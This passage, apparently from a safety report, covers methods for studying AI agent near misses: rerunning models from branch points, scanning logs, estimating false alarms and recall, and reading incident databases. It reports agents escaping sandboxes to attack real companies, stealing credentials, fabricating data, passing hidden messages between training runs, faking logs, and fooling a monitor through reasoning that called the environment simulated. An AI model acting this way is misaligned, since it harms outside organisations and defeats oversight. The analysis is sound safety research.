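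| | Reminder three turns earlier | 40% |
| | Reminder one turn earlier | 55% |
| | Reminder as the last thing it read | 90% |

Only the unedited reruns estimate how close the internal model came to doing more damage. In the terms of the earlier definition, they vary only the model's sampling. The edited reruns show what would have happened if the model had seen or thought something different, which helps explain why it stopped and what would make it stop reliably. The 100% is not evidence that the model was unlikely to continue, because the model rarely reached that thought by itself.

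The edits suggest that the internal model's main problem was failing to recognize that the situation was real. It always stopped when its reasoning began by stating this. But the neutral insertion may also have raised the stopping rate, from 5.5% to 14%, so the effect of the other inserted thoughts is better measured against 14%.

Another worry about inserted thoughts is that the model wouldn't normally have written them. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using open-weight models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone. They tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or runs had small, unstable effects on the final decision. Sentences that the model itself generated at the point of insertion, selected for the same meaning,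 had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

Anthropic's insertions clearly affected the model's behavior, given results of 0% and 100%. But a blunt statement inserted at the start of the reasoning may have a stronger effect than a hesitant one that the model generates on its own. A cleaner test would be to generate many unedited continuations, keep those in which the model writes that the company is real, and count how many end with the model stopping.

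Recognizing that the internet might be real was not enough to stop Mythos 5 from acting outside the sandbox. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious upload, adding technical signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of reruns in which the model mentioned that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. It gave up its original route to the upload only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

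Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It had already identified the company as real, and adding a domain registration record that confirmed this made almost no difference. It acted against the company's site in 67% of reruns with the record and 69% without it. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

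The scope reminder is a barrier that wore off within three turns in the Mythos 5 reruns, so a single reminder at the start of a run lasting more than a thousand actions would probably do little. For the internal research model, Anthropic found a better remedy by intervening much earlier in the run. It added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, before it had attacked anyone else. When reruns started from the later deliberation about whether the internet was real, the model gave up within 10 turns only 40% of the time.

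### Choosing the branch point

When an agent stops itself, the natural place to start the reruns is where it stopped, but other near misses have no such obvious point. One solution is to measure the probability at many steps and see where it changes, as Shen and colleagues did for failed coding tasks.

The researchers ran an open-weight coding agent eight times on each of 150 benchmark tasks and studied 47 failed runs on tasks that it sometimes solved. For each failed run, they first generated 8 continuations from points 5 or 10 steps apart. Where the chance of success fell by 25 percentage points or more between neighbouring points, they kept halving the gap until they had narrowed the fall to one step. They then raised the number of continuations on both sides of the largest fall to 32. This took an average of 331 continuations per run. The same procedure would work for near misses, with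 the chance of harm in place of the chance of success.

The steps with the largest fall in success rate were usually unremarkable. Of these steps, 81% were reads, in which the agent looked at something and adopted a wrong idea, and only 6% were edits to the code. In one run, a file search at step 6 turned the agent towards the wrong part of the program, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. If agents drift towards harm in the same way, an investigator who starts from the alarming command will often start after the step that led to it.

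Labels made by reading the logs often didn't match the results of rerunning the model. Four OpenAI models tried to mark the first mistake in each run, but for 66% of their labels, the chance of success didn't fall at the marked step. Only 7 of their 188 answers gave the step with the largest fall. A human annotator did slightly better, but the chance of success didn't fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested from that annotator's labels.

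Many failures had no single decisive step, so the readers aren't entirely to blame. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their procedure, it picked out the exact step only 28% of the time. They found it more reliable to look for a point of no return, the first step from which the upper confidence limit on the chance of success stays below 15%. For a near miss, the equivalent would be a step where the lower confidence limit on the chance of harm is above the threshold $\tau$.

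This also affects the rule of using the highest value that $p$ reaches anywhere in a run. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose the true probability of harm is 5% at each of 20 steps, and a researcher runs 8 continuations from each. There is a 69% chance that at least one step will have two or more harmful continuations, giving an estimate of 25% or higher. To correct for this, the researcher can rerun the model from the step with the highest estimate, using fresh seeds, and report only those results.

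In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the critical step without rerunning anything. They define this step as the first failure the agent doesn't recover from. Annotators spent 62.5 hours marking it in 170 failed runs, which came from benchmarks and a Microsoft system that troubleshoots cloud services. The AgentRx software tries to find the same steps automatically. It derives checkable rules from the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far. For example, if an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, a rule checks that number against the options in the tool's reply. A language model then reads the trajectory and the broken rules and picks the critical step.

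AgentRx matched the annotators on 82.5% of the cloud troubleshooting runs, but those had a median length of only three steps. On longer runs, it matched them on 42.7% of retail tasks and about 36% of web and file tasks. It cost $0.18 per run with the rules generated in a single pass, which is cheap enough for large numbers of logs, while a language model reading the log unaided cost $0.05. But the accuracy figures measure agreement with people who read the logs, and nobody reran the agents to check that the marked steps were past recovery. The results from Shen and colleagues make this a serious gap, although their readers were looking for the first mistake, a slightly different target.

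### Testing a cause by replaying it

A fall or rise in the curve shows where the odds changed, but an investigator may also want to know whether a different action would have prevented the outcome. Canale and Soulis (2026) test this in *ReplayRCA*, using a simulated back office for an online shop. They restore the exact state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with one proposed by a diagnosing model, and let the agent continue from there in five separate runs. They then do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and subtract its success rate from the replacement's.

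The placebo is essential because some reruns succeed even when nothing is corrected. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Unless that rate is subtracted, a worthless diagnosis would be credited with those successes. After the subtraction, the best of 13 diagnosing models raised the success rate by 51.3 points across 62 failures, though the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. The neutral insertion in Anthropic's reruns serves a similar purpose.

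Canale and Soulis also had to discard many runs because their outcomes weren't stable. They replayed 78 failures and 65 successes from just before each run's first irreversible action, and kept only the runs where at least 80% of the replays ended the same way. This removed 16 failures and 24 successes. More than a third of the successes were therefore too unstable to use, which shows that a harmless outcome in a log may not recur when the run is replayed.

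Replay identifies a repair that works, but the repaired step is not necessarily the original cause of the failure. In one of the failures, an agent issued late-delivery refunds and then sent the customer an incomplete email. Several diagnosing models rewrote the email at step 43, and most of these rewrites succeeded in five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five for the placebo. Two other models instead made the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which succeeded in three out of five continuations, compared with none for the placebo. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, which produced no successes, compared with three for the placebo.

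A repair can also depend on hindsight. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it could read the whole failed run first, but by only 30.6 points when it had to watch the same runs unfold and intervene before an irreversible action. Barriers have to act without knowing how the run ends, so a successful replay may overstate what a live monitor could have prevented.

### Errors and costs

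Anthropic couldn't let its model resume attacking a real company, so another Claude model made up the tool results in the longer reruns. This could bias the 5.5%. If some of the invented results looked fake, the model may have carried on for that reason, as it did whenever Anthropic made the company look fake. The true chance of stopping would then be higher. Restoring a real environment avoids this problem, but is possible only for self-contained systems such as a code repository.

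The reruns also leave the model's earlier misconduct in its context. By action 1,238, the internal research model had spent hundreds of actions attacking its neighbours, and the Mythos 5 results suggest that a model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue. The reruns therefore measure how readily a model stops once it is attacking, and are little help in estimating how often it would start. They are even harder to interpret when a different model produced the record. Claude Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every rerun from a key point in Mythos 5's record, but almost never declined in reruns from the internal research model's record. Anthropic considers such tests an unreliable guide to how the newer model would behave, and it also built simulated versions of the incidents that start from scratch.

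Another language model graded the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader's errors tend to affect all conditions alike. These errors can distort small rates especially badly. If the grader wrongly recorded a stop in 3% of the continuations where the model carried on, and made no other errors, an observed stop rate of 5.5% would mean a true rate of about 2.6%.

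The number of continuations required limits how widely anyone can use the method. Shen and colleagues needed 15,576 for their 47 runs. Canale and Soulis used 6,258, and their whole study consumed 822 million input tokens. Ruling out a probability of harm above 1% takes about 300 continuations with no harmful ones, so doing that for 1,000 suspicious runs would take about 300,000. A developer would do better to start with a few continuations of each run and reserve the full 300 for those where the possible harm is worst.

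## Searching agent logs for near misses

Resampling takes too much compute to use on every run, so someone first has to find the runs worth rerunning. At a large developer, that can mean searching millions of logs for a handful of events. The usual approach is to run a fast automatic filter over all the logs, have a language model read the ones the filter selects, and have people check the ones the model flags. Someone then has to grade the confirmed events by severity, merge duplicates and work out how much activity the search covered.

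### What to record and how long to keep it

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what developers should keep so that investigators can explain an incident. The paper is about harmful incidents, but most of its list is just as useful for near misses.

| What to record (after Ezell and colleagues) | Use in a search for near misses |
|---|---|
| Tool calls the agent made or attempted, with any errors | Finding actions that a barrier stopped |
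| Outputs of classifiers and other guardrails | Seeing which barrier acted and which ones remained |
| Prompts, outside content and reasoning text | Choosing a branch point and rerunning the model from it |
| Model version, settings, random seed and change log | Rerunning the same system, and counting each version separately |
| State of each tool before, during and after use | Judging what the action would have done |
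| Timestamps and anonymised session identifiers | Merging duplicates and measuring exposure |

Attempted calls are the easiest of these to lose. If the software logs only executed calls, a delete command blocked by a permission check may leave no trace outside the agent's own text.

It is harder to decide how long to keep logs for near misses than for harm events, because nobody complains about a near miss. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs them or if the agent does risky work, such as handling a user's money. They cite Anthropic's policy as of 2025 of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Extending the period after an event only works if someone notices the event before the logs are deleted. One of the Anthropic incidents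 described below happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. It was recorded in a test log, which a 30-day rule would have deleted by March.

Logs can also have gaps that nobody notices. When OpenAI split up one of its services in November 2025, a missing setting caused some audit-log events from its developer platform to be lost. OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events, so it discovered the problem only in February 2026, after customers reported it. If the same fault affected agent trajectories instead of audit logs, it would lower the count of near misses and make those three months look unusually safe. Logs are also unreliable if the agents they describe can alter them.

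### Anthropic's two scans

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic checked its own logs in response. Until then it had monitored some high-risk tests live, but after most evaluations it had run automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts.

The July scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found the three incidents discussed in the previous section, involving the internal research model, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. To save time, Anthropic had used an agentic search, which missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate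 the incidents independently.

The missing batch contained a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the target the same network address as another machine. It tried to abort the task, but a configuration error stopped the abort command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also got into an outside organisation's machine, used a password it found there to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information.

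A better classifier wouldn't have found this incident in July, because the batch wasn't among the logs Anthropic examined. Anyone planning a search should therefore first check that the list of logs is complete, for example by comparing it with billing or computing records.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and others from many non-cybersecurity evaluations, training environments and subagents (agents that other agents start to do part of a task). A filter selected the 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

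This is good evidence that Anthropic had few other break-ins of the same kind, but it is only weak evidence about near misses. The logs came largely from testing and training, so we can't infer from the result what happens in customer use. An agent that nearly wiped a local database would probably have left no sign of internet access, so the filter would have discarded its log. Anthropic also didn't publish a count of milder events. Because the scan was a search for serious incidents, counting near misses would need a different filter and a much lower threshold for reporting.

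### False alarms

The four incidents spanned seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs of one test. If the second stage flagged all seven but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other transcripts, the real cases would be mixed in with about 9,200 false alarms. The table shows how this depends on the error rate.

| Share of harmless transcripts wrongly flagged | False alarms among 9.2 million | Share of flags that are real |
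|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.001% | 92 | 1 in 14 |
| 0.0001% | 9 | 3 in 7 |

One person checking 9,200 flags at 10 minutes each would need about 1,500 hours. Ten minutes is optimistic for runs like these, in which the models worked for 10 to 34 hours.

An error rate of 0.1% would also be very good by the standards of published tests. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six frontier models could tell if benchmark runs contained a mistake. On 600 software-engineering runs, of which 306 had failed, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but only 61% of its flags were correct. It therefore wrongly flagged about 161 of the 294 correct runs, or 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged about 17% of the correct runs but caught only 32% of the failures. An attack on an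 outside company is presumably much easier to spot than a subtly wrong code change, but these false-alarm rates would have to fall by a factor of more than 100 to reach 0.1%.

Near misses are also hard to find in cybersecurity tests because the agent is supposed to be attacking something. Anthropic found that the classifiers it uses to stop customers from carrying out cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents from July. But they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. A classifier that responds to hacking in general can't separate authorised attacks from unauthorised ones, so the reviewing model also has to be told which systems were in scope.

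A second review by another model can remove many of the false alarms. If it wrongly upholds 1% of the 9,200, 92 remain. However, it will also reject some real near misses, and if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, far more than 92 false alarms will remain.

False alarms are easier to handle when the aim is to count near misses rather than find every one. Suppose 920 of the 9.2 million transcripts contained a near miss and the reviewing model flagged all of them, along with its 9,200 false alarms. The total number of flags would be 11 times the number of near misses. To correct for this, people could check 500 flags chosen at random instead of reading all 10,000 or so. If they found 45 real near misses, they could estimate the total at about 900, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 700 to 1,200. Sampling wouldn't help find the seven break-ins, since a random 500 flags would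 most likely contain none of them.

### What detectors miss

Rahman and colleagues also audited 2,518 benchmark runs for unsafe actions and found 65, most of them destructive operations such as overwriting files, deleting data and wiping databases. About 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk. In one run, which the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

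A scan for suspicious text patterns would have missed 77% of the 65 actions. The wording of a command often doesn't show whether it is dangerous. For example, an ordinary command to save a file destroys data if it overwrites a file that has no backup.

Human annotators had labelled individual steps in these runs as correct or incorrect, and 54% of the unsafe actions were on steps marked correct. The annotators counted a step as an error only if it led the agent away from solving the task, so deleting someone's data to free up space could be marked correct if it helped the agent finish. Labels created to measure performance are therefore a poor substitute for a safety review.

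The figure of 65 is uncertain. The audit started with a keyword scan, so it may have missed unsafe actions that used unexpected wording, and its two model judges gave different estimates of how common unsafe actions were. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 of the runs that the benchmarks scored as solved included an irreversible, destructive action.

In about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. The agent's first mistake had usually come much earlier, so having a model read only the end of each run would save money but often miss that mistake.

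A monitor that reads the whole transcript can also miss an incident. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, a language model that reviews agents' work after the fact, on the three July incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5's reasoning text repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and on that basis the monitor classified the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning text and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

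The internal research model's incident suggests that seeing an agent's reasoning can still help a monitor. The monitor flagged the incident, probably only because the model had realised what it was doing and described the harm in its reasoning. The tool calls and results alone didn't trigger the monitor, perhaps because they contained too little evidence that anyone had been harmed.

A sensible compromise is to review each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning text, and flag it if either review finds a problem. This would have caught everything in these three incidents, but it would cost about twice as much and could nearly double the false alarms. Three cases are too few to show how often the extra review would help, but there is a strong reason to do it, because Anthropic found these failures in its most worrying incident.

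### Checking, grading and merging

Reviewers can easily get into the habit of dismissing flags. If only 1 flag in 1,300 is real, a reviewer who rejects every one will be right more than 99.9% of the time. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some training environments as flawed, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also mix known real cases into the reviewers' queue and see how many they reject.

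Human reviewers can also be too quick to accept an agent's explanation. In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After rerunning the models and studying their internal activity, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. A reviewer deciding whether an event was an innocent mistake should look first at what the agent did and what evidence it had.

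Severity grades for near misses should describe the harm that could have followed, and reviewers should record the probability of that harm separately. Combining the two too early makes a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a customer database look the same as a trivial mishap. A grade also shouldn't depend on how hard the event is to investigate, because a simple case can be very serious. OpenAI's procedure for disclosing misaligned behaviour sorts cases into three tracks by how much investigation they need, which is reasonable for scheduling but doesn't measure severity. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI publishes a case within 6 business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs minor investigation, and allows more time for complex cases.

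Merging duplicates requires deciding what counts as one event. Opus 4.7's four attacks had the same cause and victim, so they count as one incident when deciding what to fix, but as four when estimating how often a run goes wrong. The log format can also create false duplicates, because a subagent's dangerous attempt may appear both in its own log and in the log of the agent that started it. The simplest solution is to give each event two identifiers, one for the run and one for the underlying cause.

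### OpenAI's review and an outside search

OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' internet use during training and evaluation, in what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called an "extensive and ongoing review". On 16 September 2026 it disclosed six incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six involved unreleased models or training runs. In one, a model found an exposed access key on the code-sharing site GitHub, used it to look for earnings figures, and made the figures up when it couldn't find them. In another, models in supposedly separate training runs exchanged answers by leaving messages in an internal software repository.

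On 25 September, OpenAI said that its agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and had used Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It said it had found no access to non-public SEC information. Two people briefed on the matter said the company was still trying to establish everything its agents had done, two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). Any count of cases from that point is therefore provisional, and it can't be turned into a rate without the number of logs searched.

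Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI systems, was searching at the same time and found evidence that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases, so this was a near miss if the hack could plausibly have worked. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce also found new details about activity OpenAI already knew of, and further activity on other government sites, which it couldn't always attribute to OpenAI.

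### Estimating what a search missed

Two searches that overlap can show how much both of them missed. The method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. Suppose a developer finds $n_1$ near misses in its logs, an independent group finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same. The developer's recall is then about $m/n_2$, the share of the other group's cases that it also found. The estimated total is

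$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

For example, if the developer finds 12 near misses, the outside group finds 10, and 6 are in both sets, the developer's recall is about 60% and the total is about 20. Together they have found 16 different cases, so about 4 remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. An overlap of 5 would give a total of 24, and an overlap of 7 would give about 17. A standard correction for small samples, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1) - 1$, lowers the estimate from 20 to about 19.

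The bigger danger is that the searches aren't independent. Suppose there are 20 obvious near misses and 20 subtle ones, and each search finds 80% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. Each will find 18, with about 13 in common, and the formula will give a total of 25 instead of 40. Two language models reading the same logs are likely to miss the same cases, especially if the same misleading explanation can cause both to overlook a near miss. A search of company logs and a search of traces on the open web are a better pair because they use different evidence. Reviewers also have to match the cases correctly, since failing to recognise a shared case makes the overlap too small and the estimated total too large.

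A developer can also measure recall by planting known cases in the logs and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 40 out of 50, its recall on cases of that type is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The developer should plant the cases before the first filter, because each stage of the search can miss some. If the filter passes on 95% of real cases, the reviewing model flags 80% of those and people uphold 90% of the flags, the final recall is 68%.

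Anthropic's larger scan provides a small test of this sort, because it found all four known incidents. But a scan with only 47% recall would still have a 5% chance of finding all four, so the result is compatible with missing about half of such incidents. The result may also overstate the scan's recall, because the people who designed the scan already knew about those four.

Planted cases cover only what their designers think to include. A set without misleading reasoning text would not have revealed the flaw in the monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident. Planted cases also don't reveal a missing batch of logs, as in July, because designers can't plant cases in logs they have forgotten.

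Reviewing a random sample of the discarded logs, which seems like a more direct check, works well for common near misses but not for very rare events. Anthropic's filter discarded about 472 million transcripts. If a reviewer found no incidents in 3,000 of them, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the incident rate at 1 in 1,000, which still allows for about 472,000 incidents. The same sample would contain about 30 near misses of a kind that occurs in 1 run out of 100.

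### Choosing the denominator

The number of logs searched is often a poor measure of exposure. The three July incidents involved six runs out of the 141,000 transcripts in that scan, or about 1 in 23,500. All four incidents involved seven runs out of the 481 million transcripts in the larger scan, or about 1 in 69 million. The rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts, most of which probably gave little opportunity for this kind of attack.

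The 1-in-23,500 figure is closer to a useful rate, but it also includes runs that may never have had internet access, and it leaves out the batch that the July scan missed. The best denominator would be the number of cybersecurity runs in which the agent could reach outside systems. Run length matters too, because an agent that works for 34 hours has far more chances to cause damage than one that finishes in a minute. It therefore helps to record the number of runs, tool calls and working hours, and how many runs had access to whatever could be harmed. Subagent logs should not count as separate runs.

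Anthropic estimated the rate of one milder kind of misbehaviour in training, in which a model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it on the grounds that the environment was simulated. It had a model grade samples from particular families of tasks and weighted the results by how many episodes those families contained. For Mythos 5, the estimate was about 0.025% of all training episodes, mostly in tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface.

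The environments really were simulated, so these episodes weren't near misses for real harm. But the method is closer to what a near-miss census would need. Sampling the families where the behaviour is concentrated also lowers the ratio of false alarms to real cases. A grader with a 0.1% error rate would produce about four false alarms for every real case if it went through all the episodes.

### Searching customer logs

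Customer logs are the best evidence about ordinary use, but they contain private information. OpenAI has described using models to search past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow the company to use their data to improve its models. The models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and check whether ChatGPT might have caused this by doing something wrong. OpenAI found that these conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain the problems it was looking for. If 1 conversation in 10,000 has a problem, the filter raises the rate to only about 2 in 10,000. The filter also won't find near misses that the user never notices, which are probably common when agents work unattended.

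OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of customers' agents and can stop a conversation. According to the documentation, a flag means only that the actions need review, and the system can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. A count of its flags would therefore have the same weaknesses as the counts from testing.

Privacy agreements can also bias the measured near-miss rate. OpenAI and Anthropic offer some approved customers agreements not to store their data by default. Suppose 70% of agent runs are available for review and have a near-miss rate of 1 in 10,000, while the other 30% belong to companies with more sensitive systems and have a rate of 3 in 10,000. The developer would measure a rate of 1 in 10,000, but the overall rate would be 1.6 in 10,000. The developer could instead run the detector during the session and keep only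 a count and a severity grade. This would need the customer's agreement, and nobody could later check the flags or apply a better detector.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs and that developers keep complete versions for investigators who need them. Investigators especially need the complete version when they rerun a model. Anthropic's internal research model sometimes stopped when given the real company's name but never when given a fictitious one, so an investigator who reran it from a log with the names changed would have wrongly concluded that it never stops.

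## Incident databases and the rules that feed them

A developer that searches its own logs can count the runs it searched and estimate how many cases it missed. Everyone else relies on public collections of incidents, which contain only events that somebody noticed, disclosed and wrote up. Near misses are especially easy to lose at each step.

### The main collections

| Collection | What gets in | Where the events come from | Near misses |
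|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Failures of AI systems of all kinds | Public reports, grouped by incident | Optional labels separate potential harm from realised harm |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards involving AI of all kinds | News stories, grouped by event | Filed as hazards |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent failures, and weaknesses that researchers have demonstrated | 17 kinds of public source, including other databases, vendors, courts and the press | Marked as causing no realised harm, like the demonstrations |
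| METR's catalogue | Cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions | METR's own tests, company publications and confidential reports | Included, but not separated from harm events |

The OECD uses "incident" only for events that did harm, so a near miss can enter its monitor only as a "hazard". That term also covers circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm. A blocked delete command and a carelessly shared password could therefore both be labeled hazards, although Wei and Heim would call the blocked command a near miss and the shared password a situation.

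Neither of the two general collections requires the details that matter most for agents, such as which tools the agent had and whether a barrier held. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a collection with fields for these details. They admit a record only if they can retrieve a source and quote a passage that establishes the event. Their search produced 602 candidates, which left 487 records after they merged duplicates. The records cover disclosures from 2022 to early September 2026.

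The registry separates realised harm, where a real person or organisation suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, which counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. That counts as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

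METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* held 44 cases in June 2026. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is behaviour within the task's bounds, and the highest is resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. The scores describe how strong the barriers would have had to be, not how likely they were to fail, so they can't replace the probability of harm, $p$.

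In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. That finding soon needed revisiting because Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer had faked parts of their own activity logs.

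### Why none of them gives a failure rate

The number of records a collection contains about one company's agents depends on five things:

$$N = E \times r \times d \times s \times a$$

Here $E$ is the exposure, $r$ is the rate of events, $d$ is the share of events that somebody notices, $s$ is the share of noticed events that become public, and $a$ is the share of public events that the collection finds and includes. Readers see only $N$, but they usually want to know $r$.

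Suppose two companies each log 10 million agent runs, and 1 run in 100,000 is a near miss, so each company has 100 near misses. The first company notices 80% of them and publishes half of those, so 40 become public. The second notices 20% and publishes a tenth of those, so 2 become public. Judging by the public totals, the more open company's agents would seem 20 times as dangerous.

METR's catalogue shows how strong this effect can be. Of its 24 cases from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, most likely because Anthropic published more detail. METR believes most of these 24 cases happened in real use. It took another 18 from its own capability tests, choosing those it found most interesting among more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. METR adds that there were probably more failed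 attempts, which would be near misses that were never recorded.

A percentage calculated within a collection is no safer than a count. In the Agent Incident Registry, a generative AI agent acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. It is tempting to conclude that about a quarter of agent failures do damage, or that the other three quarters were near misses. Kumar and colleagues warn explicitly that the 24% reflects the composition of their collection and not the risk of deploying an agent. The breakdown by how each event became public shows why:

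| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Nearly all the records without realised harm are vulnerability disclosures and demonstrations, in which someone deliberately looked for a weakness. If researchers had published twice as many of these, with the same small share causing harm, the share of all records with realised harm would have fallen from 24% to about 15%, even if agents behaved the same. One security-research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

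Only the first two rows of the table could contain near misses, and they hold 78 harm events but only 16 events without harm. We'd expect the reverse, since near misses should be far more common than harm events. If they are ten times as common, a harm event was almost 50 times as likely as a near miss to be recorded in the registry. The registry may hold even fewer than 16 near misses, because some of the attempted attacks may have had little chance of succeeding.

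Comparisons between types of agent have the same problem. Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm is 54% for fully autonomous agents and 8% for assistants that act only while a user is working with them. But far more of the assistant records are vulnerability disclosures. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted their full catalogue so that each group had the same mix of disclosure types, the shares were 45% for fully autonomous systems and 42% for assistants. The raw gap is therefore poor evidence that autonomy makes a difference. The adjusted figures don't rule out a difference, though, because some of the underlying groups contain only one or two records.

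Press attention also changes over time. A monitor built from news stories records more events when more journalists cover AI, so a rising annual total doesn't establish that the failure rate is rising. Duplicates inflate the count too. The Agent Incident Registry would have been almost a quarter larger without its 115 merges of duplicate records. Adding up several collections makes double counting worse because they overlap by design. For example, the MIT AI Incident Tracker consists of relabelled records from the AI Incident Database.

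The capture-recapture method in the previous section, which estimates missing cases from the overlap between two searches, doesn't work on these duplicates. Kumar and colleagues point out that their sources overlap and aren't random samples, so the duplicates can't show how many events nobody disclosed. A near miss that a company kept to itself won't appear in any source, even though a widely reported break-in will appear in almost all of them.

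The collections are much better at showing what kinds of failure exist. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 agent test cases that all involve an attacker hiding instructions in something the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, such as agents running destructive commands or publishing things without being asked. A developer who tested only with InjecAgent would miss failures like these.

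The records are less useful to engineers who want to know which barriers work, because the sources for 390 of the 487 contain no information about what any safeguard did. Kumar and colleagues also note that companies seldom report cases in which a control held and blocked an action. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

### What the law requires now

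Laws could fill some of these gaps by making companies report events they would otherwise keep private, but as of the start of December 2026, none of the main laws requires a company to report an ordinary near miss.

| Rule | Status | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not covered, apart from some cases of deception |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Take effect at the start of 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
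| EU AI Act | In force | Not covered |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Supporting data in a report on a serious incident |
| US key practices for training and evaluation | Voluntary | Defined and covered |
| White House disclosure process | Officials are designing it | Not yet specified |

#### California and other states

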